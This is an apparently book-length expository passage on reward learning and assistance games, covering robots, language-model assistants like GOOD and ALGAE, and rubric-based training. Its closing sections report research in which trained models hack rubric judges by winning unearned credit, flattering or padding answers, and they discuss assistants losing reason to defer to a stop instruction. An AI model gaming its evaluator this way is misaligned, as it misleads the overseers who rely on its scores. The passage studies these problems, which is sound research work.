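Bobu and colleagues taught the arm six features this way, including the laptop, keeping the cup upright and respecting a person's space. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the real ones, even in positions far from any trace. The arm learned only the general shape of the most complicated feature, which penalised hitting two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them.

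They then compared the method with a network that learned from demonstrations, in three tasks where the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The rewards learned with feature traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations contained more states. The robot also planned better paths with these rewards.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught three features to a simulated robot arm, because the pandemic prevented them from using the real one. The features they taught were far better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096). Rewards built from these features still outperformed the network trained on expert demonstrations, although experts supplied the corrections that set the weights.

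But the researchers had told the participants which features to teach. Someone who pushes a robot away may not know exactly what bothers her. Bobu and colleagues point out that she also might not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

The researchers also had to choose which inputs the robot used to learn each feature. The available inputs included the positions of the robot's joints and the surrounding objects, and the orientation of its hand. When the network received both positions and orientations, it picked up accidental correlations between them, so the researchers trained each feature on one or the other. This required them to decide in advance that the laptop feature was about position and the cup feature about orientation.

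In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) go further and have people teach every feature from scratch before teaching the reward. This usually beat learning from demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear with features taught by novices in simulation. Bobu and colleagues also point out that choosing a finite set of features limits which rewards the robot can learn, whether it combines them with a weighted sum or a neural network.

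The 2025 experiments with personalised language models spread the work of learning features across many people, so each user does far less than if she taught a feature by hand. This approach helps a user only if her preferences depend on something that also varied in the group's choices. A robot serving someone with an unusual concern would still need a way to notice the concern and ask about it, perhaps using features that a language model suggests.

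### Flexible rewards over a fixed list

Another way to avoid choosing the reward form is to let its complexity grow with the data. Statisticians call such models nonparametric, although they usually have many parameters. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel says how closely the rewards of two states should be related:

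k(x, x′) = c · exp(−½ Σⱼ λⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²).

Here xⱼ is the value of feature j, c sets the overall scale, and λⱼ sets how much feature j matters. If two states differ by 1 on a single feature with λ = 1 and c = 1, the kernel is 0.61, so the algorithm can infer a good deal about one from the other. If they differ by 3, the kernel is 0.01 and the states are almost unrelated. The algorithm learns the λs from the demonstrations and sets them near zero for irrelevant features.

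Levine and colleagues tested this on a grid of 32 by 32 cells scattered with coloured objects. A state within three cells of one colour was bad, unless it was also within two cells of another colour, which made it good. A weighted sum of the distances can't express this rule. With sixteen or more short demonstrations, the Gaussian process learned rewards that produced behaviour as good as the true reward produced, including on new grids. It still worked when the researchers added irrelevant colours.

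A Gaussian process could also represent the man's preference for red wine with steak and white with fish, because it can model how the effect of one feature depends on another. But it can combine only the features it is given. In the grid experiment, these included the distance to every colour, so the relevant features were always included.

The choice of kernel is also an assumption. This one favours rewards that change smoothly, and Levine and colleagues needed a different kernel for rewards that stay constant over wide regions and then change abruptly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) notes that such predictions depend on the features, because the model expects states with similar features to have similar rewards. It adds more layers of Gaussian processes to learn a better representation, which moves the assumption about similarity to those layers.

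Other methods build new features from old ones. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) joins simple features with "and", keeping those relevant to the demonstrated behaviour. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) also builds features this way and reports accurate predictions of taxi drivers' behaviour from GPS records. Such a method could combine "red wine" and "fish" into "red wine and fish", but it couldn't build "too noisy" from features that describe only the menu.

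This flexibility requires more data. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) compares a linear reward with a Gaussian process and finds that the linear reward needs fewer examples when suitable features are available, while the Gaussian process can work with much less expressive features.

### Caution where the reward is untested

None of these methods helps with a feature that has never affected anyone's behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from that problem. A designer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind, and the robot treats it as evidence about what she wants in those situations instead of following it literally everywhere.

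Suppose a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps that contain grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her stated reward doesn't penalise it. The robot assumes that she was likely to choose a stated reward w̃ if it produced good behaviour on the training maps:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(βw·φ̃).

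Here w is her true list of weights, and φ̃ is the average total of each feature when the robot follows w̃ on those maps. The maps contain no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero, as it would be for any other reward she could have written. Her choice therefore gives the robot no information about the lava weight, and the robot's belief about that weight does not change from the prior.

This uncertainty protects the robot only if it plans cautiously. Suppose each step lowers the reward by 1, and the robot can reach the target in six steps by crossing one cell of lava or in ten by going round. It assigns equal probability to the lava cell being worth −10, 0 or 10. The average is zero, so the short route has an expected value of −6, compared with −10 for the long one. But the short route could be worth as little as −16. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the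 best worst case, so it goes round.

In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the stated reward literally, even when it had no lava feature and received only 50 raw measurements of each cell, with no terrain label. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, and the cautious robot then had no way to detect that the terrain was new.

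*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible true rewards the robot considers can differ from the set of rewards the designer can choose from. Alice could therefore write a simple rule about dirt and grass while the robot allowed for preferences about anything it can measure. This is an advantage over the standard assistance game, in which the robot assumes the designer's form of the reward is correct.

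This caution has drawbacks, since a robot that avoids everything new will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. The worst case also depends on where the designer sets zero. If she describes actions so that one of them has a value of zero under every possible reward, a worst-case planner will choose it over any alternative that might have a negative value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting zero at the average behaviour on the training maps. They suspect this worked because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of path.

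In the office, a robot that allowed for the possibility that its designer disliked scrap would know that she had tested it only on handwork. It would make the mixed run to be safe. If she didn't mind scrap, she would lose 25 units every time, but the robot could avoid the loss by asking her once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be key to handling misspecified rewards. They also say the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward, so the robot's family of reward functions must already include scrap or some measurement related to it.

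### Does learning the form lead to a regress?

Every method in this section replaces one assumption with another at a higher level. Feature traces don't require a complete list of features, but they need a suitable network, the right inputs and a person who knows what is missing. A Gaussian process doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum, but it needs a kernel. Choi and Kim's method needs simple features to combine, and inverse reward design needs a prior over rewards. A critic could say that this only moves the original problem to the new assumptions, because a learner with the wrong kernel can become confident in the wrong reward, just as one with the wrong features can.

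A learner with limited evidence needs some assumption to connect what it has seen to what it hasn't. The robot that watched a woman store boxes downstairs learned nothing about the upstairs shelves when it treated every reward function as equally likely. So relying on an assumption isn't a problem in itself, but relying on one that evidence can't correct is.

Suppose the robot in the box example gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that only height matters, and otherwise treats the four places as independent. This time it watches her on both floors. She puts five boxes on the high shelf downstairs and five on the floor upstairs. If only height matters, she would do this only if she were indifferent and chose that pattern by chance, which has a probability of about 0.0005. If the places are independent, the probability is about 0.07. The robot's probability that only height matters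 falls from 0.9 to 0.06, and it starts putting boxes on the floor upstairs.

A robot whose reward family contained only rewards based on height would have to conclude that she doesn't care where the boxes go. It would choose at random upstairs, however many boxes it watched her store. The first robot began with nearly the same assumption but was able to abandon it.

Some of the methods above can revise their higher-level assumptions in this way. Levine and colleagues learn the kernel's λs from the same demonstrations as the reward. They still need a prior for the λs, which adds another level. But a prior that only favours some values does less harm than a fixed list of relevant features, because enough evidence can outweigh it. The regress continues in principle, but each further level can matter less in practice if it leaves more possibilities open.

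This defence has limits that matter more for rewards than for ordinary prediction. A weather model with a bad assumption eventually makes bad forecasts, which its designers can see. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an assistant with a wrong model of the human may never make a bad prediction. The evidence may also come too late, as when a robot can learn about lava only by driving through it. The robot with the boxes could revise its belief in time because it watched her upstairs before working there alone.

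Learning at a higher level also can't recover anything the inputs leave out, such as scrap that the office robot never measures. Milli and colleagues advise including too many features rather than too few. A designer who records more than seems necessary gives the robot a chance to discover what matters, but the robot then needs more data to rule out what doesn't.

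## Can goals stated in ordinary language replace a fixed set of parameters?

The woman whose office robot can't measure scrap could tell it, "Don't waste wire." No value of θ in the office-supplies family expresses that, but most English speakers and a large language model would understand it. If θ were a list of such sentences, the designer wouldn't have to anticipate scrap, noise or anything else the woman might bring up. The robot would still need a way to measure how much wire a run wastes, but it would know to look for one.

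### A set of goals that can grow

In 2025 a group of researchers built the open-universe assistance game, a framework based on this idea. They reject the standard game's assumptions that the human's preference stays fixed during play and that it belongs to a set the designer defined beforehand. The first assumption fits poorly with the evidence that people form preferences as they go. In a small formal change, θ becomes a set of goals written in ordinary language, whose number and content can change from step to step.

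Suppose a woman asks a shopping assistant to get what she needs for a cake. At that point θ is {buy cake ingredients}. A few messages later she mentions dairy, and θ becomes {buy cake ingredients, no dairy}. Perhaps she knew about the dairy all along and forgot to say so, or perhaps she only thought of a guest's allergy when the assistant asked about butter. The standard game has no room for the second case, and it can handle the first only if the designer has already included a parameter for dairy. The reward counts the goals that the current state satisfies:

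R(s, θ) = Σ_{g∈θ} 1[s satisfies g].

The standard definition puts no limit on Θ, so a designer could already let Θ contain every list of English sentences, including "no dairy". With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words and 10³²⁰ lists of eight such strings. Most of these lists are gibberish, and there are fewer of them than the 10⁴⁰⁰ houses in the Minecraft game, but they cover far more kinds of wish. Enlarging Θ this way still doesn't let θ change over time, which the standard game forbids. A set that large is also useless without a prior over it and some way to search it. The researchers propose that a language model can supply both.

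### How GOOD ranks candidate goals

In a method called GOOD (goals from open-ended dialogue), the assistant keeps a pool of candidate goal sets, each a guess at everything the user currently wants, and updates the pool as the conversation goes on.

1. A language model reads the conversation and proposes new candidates. Each is a list of up to eight goals, which may be vague or specific.
2. The model removes candidates that now look unlikely. A candidate that has lost five comparisons also goes.
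3. The model compares the remaining candidates in pairs. For each pair it decides which one better describes what the user wants, or whether both are equally likely or equally unlikely. To save money, the method samples only 30% of the possible pairs.
4. The wins and losses give each candidate a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion.
5. Candidates with a high enough mean and a low enough variance guide the assistant's next action. The rest suggest topics to ask about.

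A candidate with w wins and l losses gets the distribution Beta(w + 1, l + 1), which has

mean = (w + 1) / (w + l + 2) and variance = (w + 1)(l + 1) / [(w + l + 2)² (w + l + 3)].

By default the mean must be at least 0.85 and the variance at most 0.02. Suppose there are eighteen candidates, so each takes part in about five comparisons. Three of them might have the following results.

| Candidate | Wins | Losses | Mean | Variance | What happens |
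|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake ingredients, no dairy | 5 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.015 | Guides the shopping |
| Cake ingredients, fully vegan | 4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.026 | The assistant may ask about it |
| A ready-made cake | 0 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.015 | Leaves the pool |

Four wins without a loss give a mean of 0.83, which is slightly too low. A candidate with one loss needs eleven wins. The variance limit never matters at these settings, because any candidate with a mean of 0.85 or more has a variance of about 0.015 or less.

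The mean estimates how often the candidate beats its rivals, not the probability that it is right. It depends on what else is in the pool, as does the Borda count that reward models learn from pooled choices, so the least bad of eighteen wrong guesses could win every time. The variance can also mislead, because it tends to fall as comparisons add up, even when they all rest on the same remark from the user. In a standard assistance game, by contrast, the belief changes only when the human acts.

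GOOD also has no explicit human model. The language model's implicit knowledge of what people mean replaces both the formula P(aᴴ | s, θ) and the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an assistant has to get these assumptions from somewhere, and a model trained on a lot of human writing is a reasonable source. But nobody can write down the resulting assumptions, which makes it impossible to prove much about them. GOOD comes with no claim that it acts optimally or that its beliefs converge on the user's goals.

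### Tests with simulated users

The developers tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household chores in a simulated home, and programming, which included writing new Python functions and repairing existing software. Language models played the users from written profiles. One user, Zoe, is a busy marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and loves lemon drizzle cake. The developers instructed the simulated users not to reveal their preferences too quickly, so the assistant had to ask.

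GOOD's developers compared it with two baseline assistants that keep no list of goals. One reads the whole conversation before it acts, and the other reads a summary. They also tried a simpler version of GOOD, which skips the comparisons and asks the language model to pick the most likely candidate. Another language model scored the results. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD did as well as or better than both baselines on the final task, at a slightly higher cost per round. But the developers tested seven configurations of GOOD and only one of each baseline, so GOOD had more chances to match or beat them.

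GOOD scored highest by a wide margin on interpretability, which measures how well an observer can trace each action to a goal. The developers acknowledge that this was bound to happen because the scoring penalised any assistant that displayed no goals.

People also scored some of the same kinds of output, from runs with an older language model, to check the automated judge. All scores below are percentages.

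| What was scored | Judge | Full conversation, no goal list | GOOD with comparisons | Simpler GOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery cart | People | 65.1 | 74.8 | 76.8 |
| Grocery cart | Language model | 76.2 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| Household actions | People | 43.8 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Household actions | Language model | 29.1 | 75.9 | 48.1 |
| Grocery conversation | People | 68.6 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Grocery conversation | Language model | 76.9 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
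| Household conversation | People | 66.5 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| Household conversation | Language model | 84.6 | 89.1 | 86.9 |

People scored both versions of GOOD above the baseline every time, which is better evidence for the method than any of the automated scores. The reported correlations between people and the automated judge are 0.99 for grocery carts and 0.85 for household actions, but each is based on only three pairs of averages, and neither would pass a conventional significance test. On household actions, the automated judge put GOOD with comparisons 47 points above the baseline, while people put it 20 points above. In both domains, people and the automated judge also disagreed about which version of GOOD held better conversations.

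The people's scores differ little between the two versions. Keeping an explicit list of goals seems to help, but it's less clear that the Beta distributions help.

None of these experiments involved a person with wishes of her own. The human judges compared a cart or a transcript with a profile the researchers had written. Each profile is a few sentences long, the same form in which GOOD records goals. Similarly, every true θ in the Minecraft study came from the assumed family. A real shopper might want something she couldn't put into words, or might not notice that she wanted it until she saw the cart.

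### Goals that never occur to the model

The developers also tested the ranking step alone on 30 multiple-choice questions, with the right answer standing in for the user's goal. When the pool held all five answers to a question, each in four wordings, pairwise comparison found the right one every time. Asking the language model directly for the most likely candidate worked about 60% of the time.

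When the model had to write ten candidates itself, the accuracy of pairwise comparison fell to 33%, no better than methods without it. The questions aren't about preferences, and some may be nearly impossible to answer without seeing the options, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. But the drop suggests that ranking candidates is easier than writing them, and that problems arise when the right goal isn't among the candidates.

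GOOD has one safeguard against this. A placeholder candidate that stands for "something else" always stays in the pool, and the language model is supposed to choose it when the alternative looks unlikely. This is an improvement on the office-supplies robot, which cannot represent the possibility that its whole family might be wrong. But the same model that failed to think of the goal has to judge whether something is missing, and the safeguard works only if the wrong candidates look wrong. If the woman baking the cake says that her sister is coming to tea, the model may settle on a birthday cake when the point was that her sister is diabetic.

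The language model can also exclude goals deliberately. The developers ask it to remove candidate goals that are unreasonable or unsafe, and not to favour any that would endanger the user. This is sensible for a shopping assistant, but it mixes a belief about what the user wants with an opinion about what she should want. If she is shopping for a three-day religious fast, the assistant might keep removing the correct description of her plans.

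A stronger check on a language model's proposals is whether they explain what a person does. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this check for robots. Its method, ALGAE, starts with a linear reward over a few known features and a handful of demonstrations.

1. The robot fits its weights to the demonstrations and plans the best path under the resulting reward.
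2. A language model receives that path, the person's path and a description of the task, and names one feature that explains the difference.
3. The language model writes a short program to compute the feature from the robot's measurements.
4. The robot adds the feature, fits the weights again and checks whether its new path is close enough to the person's. If it isn't, the process repeats.

This does much of what feature traces do without requiring the person to know what is missing. Peng and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds and on a simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee. When two features were missing, the robot's reward improved over successive rounds. The scores below come from tests with one missing feature, where the relevant object had moved since the demonstrations. They range from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

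| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model lists all features at once | Language model also sets the weights | Raw measurements only | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove to avoid | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Lava to avoid | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Water to reach | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Distance from laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
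| Angle of cup | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance from person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

ALGAE was clearly ahead in the grid worlds and on the laptop task. A language model working from the task description alone tended to propose many irrelevant features, such as the distance to every object in the room, but comparing two paths kept its proposals relevant. On the task involving distance from the person, ALGAE did no better than a language model that guessed the features and weights. In further tests with Spot, a legged robot with an arm, ALGAE's advantage grew because the real rooms contained more clutter.

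The robot had help that it wouldn't get in ordinary use. In the simulations, the researchers decided when to stop by comparing the two paths on the true features, which wouldn't be available to a real robot. Their prompt for the coffee arm also described the cup as fragile and likely to slip, and gave the positions of the laptop, the person and the tabletop. Three of the four missing features were distances from those things. Peng and colleagues state that their method works only when the language model's expectations match the behaviour the person wants.

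ALGAE also needs a difference to explain, so it can't find a feature that has never affected the person's behaviour. Even a clear difference can have several explanations. If the woman in the office supplies example orders mixed runs while the robot plans ninety staples, a language model might well suggest that she wants to avoid waste, but it might also suggest that she likes variety. Either feature would fit her orders.

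### An allergy and a favourite brand

Even when every goal is on the list, an assistant needs to know how much each one matters. The reward in an open-universe assistance game gives every satisfied goal one point. Suppose the woman's list is now {buy cake ingredients, no dairy, her usual brand of flour, under $20}. One shop has her flour and butter for $18. Another has dairy-free margarine but stocks a different flour and charges $23. The first shop satisfies three goals and the second satisfies two, so the reward favours the first, whether the woman avoids dairy as a matter of taste or because it would put her guest in hospital.

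The total also depends on how the language model words the list. If it records her usual brands of flour, sugar and vanilla as three goals, brands get three points and the allergy still gets one.

Much the same thing happened when the developers scored the grocery experiments. Zoe's cart gets up to ten points, including half a point for each of eight essential ingredients, and loses 2.1 points for the first forbidden item. The penalty is the same for peanuts, to which she is allergic, as for ingredients that are merely too sugary or too heavy for her taste. An otherwise perfect cart that contains peanuts therefore scores 7.9, which rounds to 8, the same score as a safe cart that lacks half of the essential ingredients.

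In practice, GOOD never computes this reward. A language model reads the goals and chooses what to do, and it presumably treats allergies as serious. That may make GOOD a safer shopper than its formal reward suggests, but it also means the trade-offs come from the language model instead of from θ. The user can read and correct the list of goals but can't see the weights.

Several later systems try to estimate how much a stated goal matters. The simplest clue is how the person phrases it. *MAESTRO* (2026), which concerns assistants for making bookings, has a language model label each preference "hard" if the user says "must" or "only", and "soft" if she says "ideally" or "if possible". Ambiguous cases count as soft. These rules would serve polite people badly. If a wheelchair user said she'd like a seat without steps, if possible, her request would be labeled soft.

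The user could label each goal herself as a strict rule or a flexible preference, as people do in the planning tools that *U-Define* (2026) studies. But the paper cites earlier findings that users struggle to do this, because how strictly a rule applies often depends on the situation. For example, "no dairy" might be a strict rule for the cake but a mild preference for the biscuits that only she will eat.

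An assistant can wait until two goals conflict before estimating how much each one matters. In *AWARE-US* (2026), when a database search finds nothing that meets all of the user's requirements, the assistant estimates from the conversation how important each requirement is to her and gives up the least important one. Assistants that estimated importance this way matched the preferences of the benchmark's simulated users more often than assistants that changed the request as little as possible. In the cake example, the assistant would give up the brand of flour or the price limit before the rule about dairy.

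None of these systems learns a weight from what people choose. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, do. A language model looks at pairs of options from some domain, such as films, and writes reasons for choosing each one. It then condenses the reasons into ten or fifteen named dimensions, such as emotional depth. A person's θ is a list of weights on these dimensions, and the system estimates it from her choices. After each choice, it also displays what it has inferred, for instance that she loves emotional films, and she can correct the inference. The estimate of θ minimises

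−Σₜ log P(choice t | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The first term favours weights that explain her choices, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards θ̄, the weights implied by her corrections, and μ sets the strength of that pull.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Weights on the named dimensions predicted new choices better than weights on the same number of random ones. Corrections could improve the predictions further, and participants preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes. Random dimensions are a weak baseline, but the study at least had real people express their own preferences and let them dispute the system's conclusions.

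The dimensions capture a modest share of the differences between options. For dilemmas, films and wines, they accounted for 14–17% of the variation between options, as measured in a language model's internal representation, which is roughly half of what the best possible set of the same size could capture. The method did worst on answers written by language models, the domain with the widest range of subjects, where the dimensions accounted for 6% of the variation, about a seventh of what the best possible set could capture. These percentages describe the options and not people's choices, so a dimension that accounts for little variation could still matter a great deal to someone.

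Having a language model name the dimensions also brings back a fixed list. Once it has named ten dimensions for films, θ is ten numbers, and they can't record that a viewer can't bear flashing lights unless one of the dimensions happens to cover it. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) describes a tool for choosing between language models that has a similar limit. A remark such as "I need a cheap model" shifts the emphasis among attributes already on the tool's list, such as cost and speed.

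GOOD's open list would be hard to combine with weights learned from choices, because when someone has only just mentioned a goal, they haven't yet made choices that show how much it matters to them. The assistant has never seen the woman choose between dairy-free margarine and her usual flour. It can guess the weight using a language model's general information about allergies, or ask her what she would give up to avoid the butter.

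## Could assistance games be used to train general-purpose AI?

GOOD relies on what a language model already knows about shoppers and doesn't train the model to assist them better. Laidlaw and colleagues end their AssistanceZero paper by outlining how such training could work. They propose replacing RLHF with an assistance game played entirely in conversation, and leave building it to future work.

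### A game made of messages

In the outline by Laidlaw and colleagues, the user's and the assistant's messages are the actions, and the state is the conversation so far. θ is a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection of tasks people might want done. A language model that sees θ plays the user. Developers can prompt it to act like a person or train it further on real chats. When the user ends the conversation, another language model reads θ and judges whether the assistant completed the task. For programming, θ can instead be a set of tests that the finished code has to pass, some of them hidden from both the user and the assistant.

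Suppose many tasks in the collection begin with a shop owner asking for a program that removes duplicate email addresses from her customer list. In 60% of them, the tests require the program to keep the older of two matching entries, and in the other 40%, the newer one. The assistant gets a reward of 1 if its code passes every test and 0 otherwise, and each extra exchange multiplies the reward by 0.95. If it writes the code at once, its best guess is to keep the older entry, which gives an expected reward of 0.6. If it first asks which entry to keep, the expected reward is 0.95, so training should teach it to ask. If only 3% of the tasks required the newer entry, guessing would give an expected reward of 0.97, and asking would lower it to 0.95.

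The owner says she wants the newer entry, and the assistant writes a program that seems to work. But the program treats all customers without an email address as duplicates and deletes all but one. She tries it on a short list in which everyone has an address, thanks the assistant and leaves. An assistant trained on her approval would get full reward, but in the game it gets none, because the program fails a hidden test that includes two customers without addresses. This is why Laidlaw and colleagues expect an assistant trained in the game to look for bugs that users miss.

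The reward in this game is zero until the conversation ends, and then

R(s; θ) = J(θ, s),

where J is the judge or the program that runs the tests. Nobody has to write a list of features, but the fixed reward form is still there. The collection of tasks determines which values of θ are possible, and the frequency of each kind of task acts as the prior. J then determines what counts as success. The assistant doesn't receive J as a formula. It learns what J rewards from its scores, and it learns J's mistakes in the same way.

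The assistant doesn't need to store a probability for each θ either. Most of the language-model experiments described below get results using PPO or a similar algorithm, with no separate prediction of θ. In Minecraft, PPO failed, while AssistanceZero, which predicted θ and planned, succeeded. PPO probably does better with language models because a pretrained model already sometimes asks sensible questions, which training can reinforce.

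### Rewards from tests and rubrics

Developers already use rewards much like J to train models on single answers. In mathematics and programming, a program checks the answer or runs tests. For open-ended questions, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria written for one prompt. An answer y to a prompt x earns

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ,

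where cⱼ is 1 if a language model judges that the answer meets criterion j, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. This is the weighted sum of features from the standard assistance game, except that every prompt has its own features. A reward from tests is the special case with a single criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. An answer that meets one essential and one optional criterion, but misses an important one and falls into a pitfall, scores 1.3/2.9, or about 0.45.

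One study compared ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, and scored the results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when trained on a judge's overall rating, 31.7% when trained on a judge's comparison with a reference answer, and 34.8% when trained with rubrics written by people. With rubrics written by a language model, it scored 35.9% if the rubric writer had a reference answer and 32.0% if it did not.

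Two other comparisons in these experiments showed that fixing the features and fixing the rule for combining them both made the reward worse. Using one list of generic criteria for every prompt did worse than writing criteria for each prompt. The best results overall came from letting the judge read the criteria and give the whole answer a single score, instead of adding up fixed weights.

The model in training sees the prompt but not the rubric, much like an assistant that can't see θ. However, the person acts only once, by writing the prompt, and the model can't ask her anything. If the model is unsure which criteria the rubric contains, its best option is to cover all the likely ones in its answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* and similar work therefore have a hidden goal and a score for meeting it, but lack the interaction that makes an assistance game useful.

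### Letting the assistant ask

Adding a simulated user restores the interaction. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give a language model a goal, such as an article to write or a problem to solve, and have it play a user who talks to the assistant. To score a message, they simulate several ways the conversation could continue and average the reward of each:

R ≈ (match with a reference solution) − min(λ × length, 1) + (engagement, as rated by a judge).

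The second term penalizes the text the user has to read and write. A question that improves the next few turns can therefore get a higher reward than an immediate answer.

Wu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. Training raised the share of programming problems solved from 11.0% to 13.0%, accuracy in mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the similarity of documents to the target articles from 35.0 to 36.8. The 18.5% average improvement they report is relative to the prompted model's low scores. In a study of 201 people writing documents, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

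The engagement term departs from the assistance game, in which a question is worth asking only if the answer leads to a better result. An assistant rewarded for seeming engaged may ask questions even when the answers won't improve the result. On documents, the engagement score rose from 0.62 to 0.92, but the documents improved only slightly.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) keeps closer to the original idea. It defines the value of a question as the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect now. For the shop owner's program, that is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 before subtracting the penalty for asking. The paper's training method approximates this value in the following steps.

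1. A language model splits a detailed description of a photograph into separate details.
2. It removes between 1 and 15 of them and rewrites the rest as a short request for an image.
3. The assistant asks one question for each missing detail. A simulated user with the full description answers, without volunteering anything else.
4. The assistant writes a complete description, and its reward is the share of missing details that the description contains.

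The assistant recovered 27.7% of the missing details before training and 78.2% after. When it wasn't allowed to ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses.

Pranav M R and colleagues then had 76 people try to recreate pictures with the assistant's help. The trained version increased the similarity of their descriptions to a reference description by 0.035, about twice the 0.018 gain with the untrained version. People using the trained version also answered fewer but longer questions (2.8 per picture instead of 4.9). Participants could look at the picture throughout, so their goal was fixed and visible.

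*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the game that Laidlaw and colleagues describe. In it, a language model summarises what each user wanted from a real conversation with a chatbot. A simulated user and two judges see this summary, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant's reward at the end of a conversation is the average of the judges' scores.

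| Design | What the assistant can't see | Who plays the user | Source of reward | Can the assistant ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | The rubric | Nobody, after the prompt | A judge with the rubric | No |
| Wu and colleagues | The target article or problem | A role-playing language model | Match with a reference, brevity, engagement | Yes |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | The removed details | A role-playing language model | Share of details recovered | Yes |
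| Suh and colleagues | A summary of the user's aim | A role-playing model, or one trained on real chats | Two judges with the summary | Yes |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' outline | A task description or tests | A language model, perhaps trained on real chats | A judge, or tests | Yes |

The first four are research experiments on models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none of them describes the training of a deployed assistant.

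They also lack an explicit belief about θ that lasts while the assistant works. Training can make an assistant behave as if it were uncertain, but nobody can read its uncertainty from the network or prove that it will defer to the user because of it. Pranav M R and colleagues' results show a practical drawback. When their trained assistants could choose when to stop asking questions, they usually stopped too early, and the share of details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when they had to ask one question per missing detail. Their training had rewarded good questions but had never let them choose when to stop. An assistant with a well-calibrated belief about what it still didn't know could have used that belief to decide.

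Even a perfectly trained assistant would have little reason to stay uncertain in these games. The simulated user knows all of θ and will answer questions about it, so in a long enough conversation the assistant can learn everything that affects the reward. After that, an instruction to stop gives it no new information relevant to the reward, unless the designers included users who stop it for good reasons. This is Yudkowsky's problem of fully updated deference, occurring within a single conversation.

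### Judges that reward the wrong answers

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that their game would reduce the incentive to deceive, because an assistant that fools the simulated user still gets a low score from an equally powerful judge. But the assistant would still have a reason to fool the judge.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics and used three of the strongest language models to check the judge. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the judge's newly awarded credits all three checkers rejected. In medicine, the share of rejected credits rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The stronger judge was many times the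 size of the model it was judging, so a judge that is only as capable as the assistant is less reassuring than Laidlaw and colleagues suggest.

When the judge erred, it often gave credit for two required points though the answer made only one, or accepted a passage on the right topic that never made the required claim. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites other work on rubrics reporting that models learn to flatter, praise their own answers or write at length.

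An accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checkers compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. When given the rubric, the checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

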